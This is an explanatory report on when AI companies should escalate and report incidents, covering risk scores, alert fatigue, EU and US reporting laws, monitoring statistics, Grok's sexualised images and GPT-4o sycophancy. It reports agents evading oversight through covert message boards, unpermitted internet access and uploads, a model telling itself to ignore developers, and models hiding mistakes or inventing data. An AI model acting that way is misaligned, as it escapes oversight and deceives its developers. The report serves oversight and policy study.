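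These patients were already in far more danger than the average person. Suppose a chatbot company rated a million users with the same accuracy, and 100 of them would die by suicide during the follow-up period without intervention. The rating would flag 56 of those 100, along with about 210,000 other people, so only about one in 3,750 flagged users would be among those 100. The other 44 of the 100 would receive a reassuring score.

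NICE's 2022 guideline on self-harm tells staff not to use risk scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who is discharged. The scales can still remind doctors to ask questions they might otherwise skip, and people with high scores do die by suicide more often than people with low ones. But the difference in average risk is small, so a lower score is a poor reason to refuse someone treatment.

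NICE recommends assessing people's needs instead of trying to predict who will attempt suicide. Staff ask what has happened, what the person is struggling with, whether they are safe now and who could support them, and then agree a plan. This conversation relies much less on a correct forecast to be useful, because someone who can't sleep and has just lost their home needs help whether or not they would ever have attempted suicide.

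A chatbot company could apply this fairly directly to self-harm. It could offer crisis lines and a route to a human to everyone who expresses serious distress, without first estimating who is likely to die. If a user writes that they have already taken an overdose, that is an emergency, and the company shouldn't wait for a risk score before responding.

Violence is harder to handle, because the person in danger is usually someone else and the user may not want help. Serious violence by chatbot users must also be very rare, and nobody appears to have published a measure of how well conversations predict it. A company therefore has no good basis for giving each user a violence score and calling the police when a score passes a threshold. It would have better reason to act on specific things a user has said or done, such as naming a target or claiming to have bought a weapon.

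A rule that relies on specific evidence will miss people. OpenAI's test of credible and imminent planning was such a rule, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account did not meet it. The suicide research gives no reason to think a score would have done better, but it does support giving more people a milder response, such as a second reader or a review after a set time.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore real ones too. Doctors call this alert fatigue. It is usually hard to measure, but hospital prescribing systems record how often doctors override drug warnings. In a 2020 review by Poly and colleagues, the override rate ranged from 46% to 96% across studies.

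A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. Nanji and colleagues studied three years of warnings at a large American teaching hospital and reported in 2018 that doctors had overridden 73% of those about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides across all types of warning to be appropriate. They judged nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug warnings appropriate, but only about 2% of overrides when the system suggested a different drug because of poor kidney function. A single override rate for the whole hospital would not have shown which warnings doctors were wrongly dismissing.

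An AI company could make the same measurement with little effort by recording how often responders dismiss each type of alert and asking a second person to judge a random sample of the dismissals without knowing what the responder decided. If responders are right to dismiss nearly all alerts of one type, the company should change or remove that alert. If they are often wrong, the company may need to send those alerts to someone with more time.

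The number of alerts can also jump without any change to the rule. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered Epic's sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had 35% fewer patients. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But nurses at Michigan reported being overwhelmed, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

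### Checks for an AI rule

The medical cases offer little guidance on deliberate evasion. The closest example is a patient who denies suicidal thoughts to avoid being hospitalized, but that patient isn't trying different wordings to learn which ones the questionnaire detects. A company can test for evasion by giving a few skilled testers the full rule and asking them to create harmful cases it won't catch. If the rule catches 90% of ordinary planted cases but only 30% of the testers' cases, the company should expect it to miss most users who know how it works.

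When the AI model is updated, the cases change but the rule stays the same, a little like when COVID-19 arrived. A new model might express the same dangerous plan in different words, or its agents might find routes that the old ones never tried. A sudden fall in alerts could be more dangerous than a rise, because the Michigan nurses complained about too many alerts but responders are unlikely to complain about too few.

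| Cause of failure | Check to run on an AI escalation rule |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | Test the unchanged rule on cases that arose after the team wrote it |
| A different population | Report results separately for each product, language and type of user |
| The wrong outcome | Confirm that "harmful" means actual harm, and not a ban or a referral |
| Signs that appear too late | Count only alerts that came before any employee was worried, and record the time left to act |
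| A low base rate | Before launch, estimate the false alarms per real case at full scale |
| Too many alerts | Track dismissals by type of alert, and have a second person judge a sample |
| Deliberate evasion | Give testers the rule and measure how many harmful cases they get past it |
| Model updates | Rerun the same planted cases before each release, then investigate any sharp rise or fall in alerts |

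## Do current AI reporting rules catch late harms?

Current rules mostly don't catch late harms. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States generally require a report only after harm has happened. They allow for some doubt about whether an AI system caused the harm, but much less about whether harm will happen, which is what a responder is unsure of when they see an early signal. OpenAI's disclosure policy of September 2026 covers earlier signals than the laws do, but the company decides which cases qualify.

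### Triage comes before reporting

These rules govern what a company tells a government or the public. Before a rule can apply, someone at the company has to notice a signal and recognise it as an event the rule covers. A legal deadline gives a company good reason to keep proper logs and put somebody in charge of this triage, but it doesn't help that person decide which ambiguous signals to take seriously. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a test run whose agents were scanning the company's network. A duty to report serious incidents would probably have changed nothing that day, because the staff didn't think the scanning was a serious incident.

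A company that uses a legal test as its internal test will also act too late. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows up to ten days to report a death. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a similar deadline would have fallen 235 to 264 days after OpenAI banned the account.

### The European rules

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents. Springlex's online copy of the law, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, lists the harms that count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

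The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers at most 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Providers must report if there is a reasonable likelihood that their system caused the incident, and after a death they must report on suspicion alone. They can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. According to Latham & Watkins, a law firm, the Commission's draft guidance accepts an indirect link between the system and the harm. These rules are sensible for uncertain causes, but they apply only after someone has suffered the harm.

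Article 73 probably has little to apply to yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk rules. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include the test for deciding which systems are high-risk (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have taken effect on time without the classification it depends on. The new dates for the high-risk rules are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

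Companies could benefit from adding one part of Article 73 to their internal rules now. Until a provider has told the authorities, it may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service on 5 July, it wiped the agents' message board. The company was right to act fast, but copying a system before repairing it preserves the evidence that a second reviewer will need.

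Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets specific deadlines. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists two days if a model has caused, or is reasonably suspected to have caused, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

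Under the code, the reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which can be well after the harm. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 19 or 20 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on about 24 or 25 July, two weeks after the intrusion began.

The code's most useful feature for late harms is that it requires signatories to look for them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report incidents. A company that did this would learn about some of the harms outside its own systems. Signatories must also update the authorities every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. This schedule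 would also suit ambiguous signals, but the code requires it only for serious incidents.

Some worrying events don't fit the code's categories. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the incident was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks earlier.

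Companies can still report when they may not have to, and regulators can ask questions without waiting for a report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one such filing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. But a regulator can ask about a specific early signal only if it knows the signal exists.

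### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An early warning sign triggers these deadlines only if it counts as a critical safety incident. Gomez and colleagues note that even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts only if it has led to actual harm. The law's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, so a shooting that killed eight people falls far below it.

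Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger in these laws that clearly works without confirmed harm. SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The trigger doesn't cover deception in tests designed to provoke it. It might have applied to some of what OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers could argue either way about whether an improvised message board was deceptive or made a catastrophe more likely.

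New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, starting, according to the governor's description, when they determine that it has occurred. The bill that legislators originally passed would have been better for late harms because it counted stolen model weights and failed safety controls as incidents whenever they clearly showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

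| Rule | Main trigger | Time limit | Does it cover harm that hasn't happened yet? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days from awareness of the incident | No, except that a breach of rights need not injure anyone | In effect, but most high-risk rules start later |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm or security breach linked to a general-purpose model | 2 to 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | Partly, because a security breach can precede other harm | In use, for companies that signed |
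| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, or theft or loss of control of a model that hurts people | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Only for some deception by a model | In force |
| RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Broadly as in California | Due on 1 January 2027 |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025, even if all of them had been in force, because they cover the behavior of AI systems and OpenAI was worried about what the user might do.

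### Why lawmakers wait for harm

There is a reasonable case for waiting. Companies face penalties for breaching a legal duty, so they need to know exactly when it applies, and almost any odd behaviour by a model might eventually lead to harm. If the company in the earlier million-account example had to report every flag to a regulator, it would send 10,089 reports, of which 90 concerned dangerous users. Like the company's reviewers, the regulator would have to work out which reports those were, but with less information.

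Under the World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks, countries must report every case of smallpox and a few other diseases, such as SARS and new types of human influenza. For most other outbreaks, officials answer four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes. They have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it. An AI company could set similar rules for its staff, with a short list of findings that they must always escalate and a deadline for assessing everything else.

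People also need to be able to check whether an incident meets the thresholds. Gomez and colleagues point to the AI Act's category for breaches of fundamental-rights law. To apply it, a company would have to identify every relevant legal obligation, decide what breaks each one and work out how a breach would appear in its data, which an on-call engineer can't do overnight. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident happens.

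The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, is an example of what such thresholds could look like. Its thresholds for computer failures and attacks include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two EU countries, and losses above €100,000. Staff can check most of these quickly. The thresholds also cover moderately serious events. For example, a breach affecting 10,000 users would meet the first threshold if they were more than 10% of all users, though it would be far too small to meet California's catastrophe threshold. However, most of DORA's thresholds measure damage that has already begun.

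DORA is more helpful when small incidents add up. It requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause and assess them as one. Most AI rules treat each event separately, which Gomez and colleagues see as a major weakness. At the peak of one episode, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. A reviewer might rate any one of these images as a moderate harm, even though together they were a severe one.

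A similar rule could have combined OpenAI's three signals about its package service, from late May to 5 July, into one case. But responders often don't know the root cause at first, so an internal rule should combine events that involve the same service, credential or model even before anyone has explained them.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, eleven days after the news about the wiki. Misalignment means a model behaving in ways its developers didn't intend. The framework is voluntary, and Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams put it on one of three tracks:

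- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** it publishes within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** it takes longer, generally because the case is complex and involves other organisations.

OpenAI says it will favour openness even when it isn't sure how much an incident matters. The first six reports show that this can bring in much earlier signals than the laws do:

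- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself, including directions to ignore messages from developers, in 27 summaries of its own work.
- During training, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for exposed keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made up the earnings figures it couldn't find.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public websites without asking the user, once in October and once in January.
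- Models used OpenAI's package service as a message board to exchange requests and answers between training samples that should have been separate.
- Agents uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could fetch it, although they had instructions to use only local files.

Fried and Sabin mention no injury or major damage from any of the six cases, so a rule that required confirmed harm would probably have missed them all. Other developers can now look for the same behaviour in their own models.

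But the framework governs publication, and publishing a report doesn't contain the incident. OpenAI reported the package-service message boards four months after the first one appeared and two months after the Hugging Face attack. Even a prompt report might have come too late. If someone had flagged the 27 June alert that day and it had gone straight to the minor-investigation track, that track's 12 business days would have ended around 14 July, the day after the intrusion ended. The track for cases involving other organisations is also the slowest, although those organisations may be the ones at risk. OpenAI may issue an early notice while it investigates, but security and legal obligations can delay the details.

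The deadlines also don't cover the time it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour described in the six reports over the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before publication. If both are right, OpenAI didn't notice the October upload for more than four months.

The biggest limitation is that OpenAI decides what counts as misalignment and which track a case belongs on. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) complains more broadly that AI labs alone control what the public learns about their safety incidents. Outsiders can't tell from six published cases how many others employees flagged, or why reviewers rejected them. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers see nearly all the early evidence but have the least incentive to report it, and they consider this a reason to make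 reporting mandatory. OpenAI could answer part of this criticism by publishing the number of flags and how many went to each track.

### An eight-step test

Gomez and colleagues designed their own test for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor asks eight questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
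3. Did AI help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. Did it cause a recognised type of harm, and was the harm at least level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
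7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the incident is escalated immediately, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Severe harm that countries must work together to contain is also escalated immediately. Near misses and less severe cross-border problems lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. The assessor discards the rest. The assessor doesn't consider whether anyone acted deliberately, because responders rarely know this early. The WHO likewise requires a report whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

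The team then worked through ten real incidents, asking what evidence was available at different times and what would have changed the result.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hackers using Anthropic's Claude Code; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian-linked network planting propaganda in AI training data |
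| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; military targeting systems used by Israel; the failure to report the Tumbler Ridge account |

The Moltbook case shows the value of asking about near misses. Researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million login tokens. Little harm followed, but a criminal with the same access could have done a great deal of harm. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses.

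The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the questions. Help with a biological or chemical weapon is supposed to trigger escalation before any harm occurs, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved in the alleged plot, so the case failed the first question and never reached the third. Investigators often can't establish what a chatbot contributed until they have searched a suspect's devices, so requiring confirmation first can block a trigger that is meant to work early. Article 73's standard of a reasonable likelihood would be safer, though even that may be too strict for a suspected weapon.

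### Why Tumbler Ridge was a "discard"

The assessors discarded the Tumbler Ridge case because they saw ChatGPT as a way OpenAI might have detected the danger, not as a cause of the attack. They were judging whether governments needed to coordinate a response, so discarding the case did not imply approval of OpenAI's decision. A company could fail badly in its duty to warn local police without creating a need for governments to coordinate.

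Later reporting could change the answer to the first question. If the full record showed that the chatbot had encouraged the violence or helped plan it, an assessor could reasonably call the chatbot a contributing cause. The known facts about the shooter's chats don't settle this, because someone can evade a chatbot's safeguards, or talk to it on the day of a crime, without being influenced by it.

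Even then, the case might not reach "escalate". Eight deaths could well count as severe, but containing the attack didn't require other countries' help once it was over. An alert seems more likely, especially if other violent users had got around the same safeguards. The assessor could then group the cases under the fourth question and warn other developers.

In June 2025, reviewers needed to know whether the user might hurt someone and whether the police could help. The answers would have been the same if the user had written the messages in a paper diary. The attack hadn't happened yet, so ChatGPT could not have caused it. An internal escalation rule should therefore not make whether AI is to blame the first question.

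### How much ten incidents can show

The study is good evidence that certain kinds of rule have gaps, since one clear example is enough to show that a law requiring confirmed harm misses a stolen model. It is much weaker evidence that the eight questions would work in practice. The ten hand-picked incidents included no harmless cases for comparison, and the team had no independent answers to check its results against, so it couldn't measure sensitivity or specificity. The team acknowledges that other assessors might reach different conclusions.

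Some of the results do seem to depend on judgement. The team reports that Grok's images and the psychological harm to chatbot users were escalated because, as groups, they were severe enough. But it also reports that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, which the fifth question requires. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the test has no method for adding those together. The team considered the harms severe partly because regulators had treated them that way. That is a sensible judgement, but a responder dealing with a new kind of harm wouldn't have the regulators' reaction to go on. (Some widespread harms also have no clear beginning or end, which is a further difficulty for a test built around incidents.)

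The Hugging Face attack would be a fairer trial because the framework predates the attack. The signal came in late May, when OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. It would easily pass the first two questions. The third is whether the developer had lost control. If forbidden internet access counts as loss of control, the signal would have warranted an international response six weeks before the attack. Many other runs might have warranted one too, because such boards were common. If it doesn't count, the signal would probably have led to an alert at most. Several assessors could answer the third question in a blind test like the one suggested earlier for the Tumbler Ridge account. If they disagreed, "loss of control" would need a much more precise definition before anyone could use it the way smallpox is used.

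## How can harm spread thinly over many users trigger escalation?

Some serious harms never produce a case that a responder would escalate. Suppose a chatbot agrees a little too readily with a user who thinks colleagues are spying on them. A reviewer who reads the conversation may reasonably close the case, because most people in such conversations come to no lasting harm. But if the chatbot has 500,000 similar conversations a week, some of those users will probably lose a job or end up in hospital, even though reviewers could reasonably close every case.

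Gomez and colleagues also found the opposite problem when they applied their eight-question test to standing conditions like this one. Chatbots have users in many countries, and some of those users are always in distress, so the answer to the questions about cross-border harm is always yes. A company that treated this as a trigger would always be escalating, and its staff would soon ignore the escalations.

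One proposal is to escalate when a harm changes abnormally, rather than whenever it is present. The change could be in its rate (more users seem deluded), its severity (more of them need hospital treatment) or its distribution (more of them are teenagers). Banks already handle fraud this way. They expect some losses every month and escalate when the losses exceed a tolerance they set in advance.

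Companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure each category continuously, and only then set limits. They need to limit both the rate of harm and any change in that rate, because a harm that has been constant since a product's launch would never trigger a limit on change alone.

### Adding up small increases

Suppose a company receives an average of 10 reports a week of a chatbot encouraging delusions, and wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 15. If the reports arrive independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The usual control chart raises an alarm when one week's count is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 20 or more reports.

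A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total instead. Each week the company adds the new count, subtracts a reference value k, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + count − k)

k = (15 − 10) ÷ ln(15 ÷ 10) ≈ 12.3

A count equal to k would support rates of 10 and 15 equally. Any higher count is evidence for 15 and raises the total. In this invented example, the company sets the alarm limit at 10.

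| Week | Reports | Reports minus 12.3 | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 15 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 17 | 4.7 | 12.8 |

The CUSUM chart signals in week five, though no single week comes close to 19.5. If the true rate stayed at 10, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 300 weeks, or roughly every six years. The three-sigma limit has almost the same false-alarm rate, but it would take eight weeks on average to detect a rise to 15, while the CUSUM chart would take between four and five.

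One false alarm in six years is tolerable, but a large company would need many charts. If it ran 60, for different products, languages and kinds of harm, it would get a false alarm about every five weeks. Raising the limits would make false alarms rarer but would also delay the real alarms.

### When reporting habits change

These figures hold only if people's willingness to report stays the same. If a television programme about chatbots and delusions made users 20% more likely to report, the average would rise from 10 reports a week to 12 with no change in harm. The CUSUM chart would raise an alarm about every 20 weeks.

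Hospitals have the same difficulty. In *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, As'ad (2026) points out that managers who see more reports of near misses can't tell whether safety is getting worse or staff are reporting a larger share of them. As'ad recommends dividing the number of reports by the amount of activity, such as patient-days, and considering that rate alongside figures for actual harm and reporting culture. An AI company could divide its reports by weekly users. It could also check a random sample of conversations, which doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

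Reports can also arrive in clusters, such as when members of an online forum all complain in the same week. As'ad warns that health data often vary more than standard charts assume. If the variance in the example were twice as large as expected, the three-sigma limit could give a false alarm about every eight months.

Better record-keeping can be just as misleading. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes a test in which an old vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had found the opposite. Recorded seizures had risen over the years, most likely because health plans were collecting more data. Once the researchers adjusted for that trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

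### How vaccine researchers look every week

A company that checks its data every week also has to allow for the number of checks. If it tested each week's new reports separately and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that vaccine researchers set the total chance of a false alarm in advance and use up part of it at each check, in proportion to how much of the expected data has arrived.

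American researchers do this through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links the vaccination and medical records of more than nine million people. They built its weekly monitoring partly because of RotaShield, a vaccine that went on sale in 1998 and greatly increased the risk of a dangerous bowel blockage in infants. More than 500,000 infants received it before the manufacturer withdrew it. When the researchers ran the new system on the old records week by week, it detected the problem fairly easily.

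Their early method compared the data with one suspected level of risk. For one new vaccine, it gave opposite answers depending on whether they had asked it to look for a 20% increase or a doubling. The reason is easier to see in a formula for the evidence that the risk is r times normal:

evidence = observed cases × ln(r) − expected cases × (r − 1)

Suppose they expected 100 cases and observed 120. Testing for a 20% increase (r = 1.2) gives +1.9, which mildly supports an increase. Testing for a doubling (r = 2) gives −16.8, which strongly favors no increase over a doubling. A test only for a doubling would therefore miss a true 20% rise in risk. The researchers now use maxSPRT, which tests for whichever increase best fits the data. An AI company that doesn't know how large a rise to expect would do better with this method than with the CUSUM chart above.

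In 2007, monitoring began for six outcomes after MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports a preliminary signal after about 43,000 doses, given between February 2006 and August 2007. Seizures caused by fever were about twice as common 7 to 10 days after MMRV as after separate MMR and chickenpox injections. Later analyses confirmed the finding.

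The researchers reported their findings to the government's vaccine advisers in February 2008. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the advisers voted to stop preferring MMRV to separate injections, without banning it. The CDC, the US public health agency, says they considered the available alternatives and the limited supply of MMRV. The CDC later recommended separate injections for a young child's first dose unless the parents preferred MMRV. Acting on an early signal was easy because children could get the same protection another way. An AI company that can return to an earlier version of its model is in a similar position.

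The method has also worked for drugs. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test on the records of about eight million people. The test detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two control drugs that shouldn't have triggered one.

A change in how harm is distributed calls for a different test, one that compares each group's share of the harm reports with its share of the population. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and tracked 29 groups by age and sex. The first alarm was for men aged 18 to 29. It came after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the test and its settings. The researchers already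 knew to look for myocarditis, so a live search would have been harder.

Their method assumes a limit on how much more readily than average a group reports harm. If a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and it reports harm at most 1.25 times as readily as average, its true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. An AI company could use the same calculation for teenagers if it knew roughly what share of its users were teenagers.

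The Datalink's researchers know how many people received each vaccine and can see later diagnoses whether or not anyone suspected the vaccine. Complaints to an AI company don't provide this kind of information.

### What AI companies have counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% gave explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, but OpenAI counts them separately. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages equal about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some people in more than one group.

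OpenAI counted signs of distress in conversations but didn't diagnose anyone or track what happened to them afterward. It gives no comparison with people who don't use ChatGPT, so the figures don't show whether ChatGPT users are in more distress than other people.

Signs this rare are also hard to count. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find more real cases. Suppose its system wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, and an update raised that to 1 in 1,000. The estimate would rise from 0.07% to 0.12% with no change in users' mental health. A software update could easily breach a tolerance based on these figures, so a company that changes its classifier should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a few weeks.

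*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. The most common severe type, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their values, often in ways they regretted, appeared in 0.018%.

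Sharma and colleagues think these last two figures are probably too low, because users may never come back to say what happened. But classification errors could make them too high. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a "moderate" conversation as "severe" would still count as a match. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user who became more dependent over several months.

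Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Growing use of Claude for personal matters could explain part of the increase, but the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. They couldn't tell whether the models had changed, more vulnerable people were giving feedback, or users had become more open about their problems. A tolerance would still have been useful here, since a breach is a reason to investigate even when the cause is unknown.

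Users gave higher-than-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss much of this harm, and its satisfaction figures might improve as the harm grew.

### Grok's images

In the Grok case, people outside the company did most of the counting. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images on the social network X in the nine days before 31 December 2025. That day Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images. Many users were asking it to undress women and children in real photographs.

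| Source | Images checked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |

The Center estimated a total of about 23,000 sexualised images of children from the 101 in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Its estimate for all sexualised images averages about 11,000 an hour over 11 days, well above the peak of 6,700 an hour that Gomez and colleagues cite. Even for public images that anyone could collect, the estimates depended heavily on who was counting and how.

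None of these counts measured how many real people appeared in the images or what happened to those people. The counts also left out images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. The Times had a baseline for the number of images, but not for the share that were sexualised.

More precise measurement would hardly have helped X respond faster, because Grok's output rose fourteenfold and even a basic chart would have shown that almost at once. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 recent Grok images collected on 2 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. X first restricted the feature on 8 January, limiting it to paying users, and about a week later announced a ban on editing real people into revealing clothes. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate app could still make such edits.

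On 6 January X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. An increase in use can look like success to anyone who isn't measuring harm. A set tolerance for sexualised images would have given X a reason to investigate in the first days of January, but only if someone had been required to act when it was exceeded.

### The GPT-4o update

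In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI released the harmful update partly because users liked it. It admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had begun to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that earned a thumbs up. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

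Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. It launched the update because the figures were good, despite the testers' vague unease.

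The GPT‑4o update began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the fault, but it hasn't said how many people the update harmed.

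OpenAI has called the launch "the wrong call". As with the employees who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge user, we don't know how often the testers' unease had been a false alarm. Their unease would still have been a good reason to delay the release for a few days and find out what was bothering the testers.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the figures look good. It also said it would:

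- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to what testers notice when they use a model
- improve its automated tests and its trials with small groups of users
- let volunteers try some updates early
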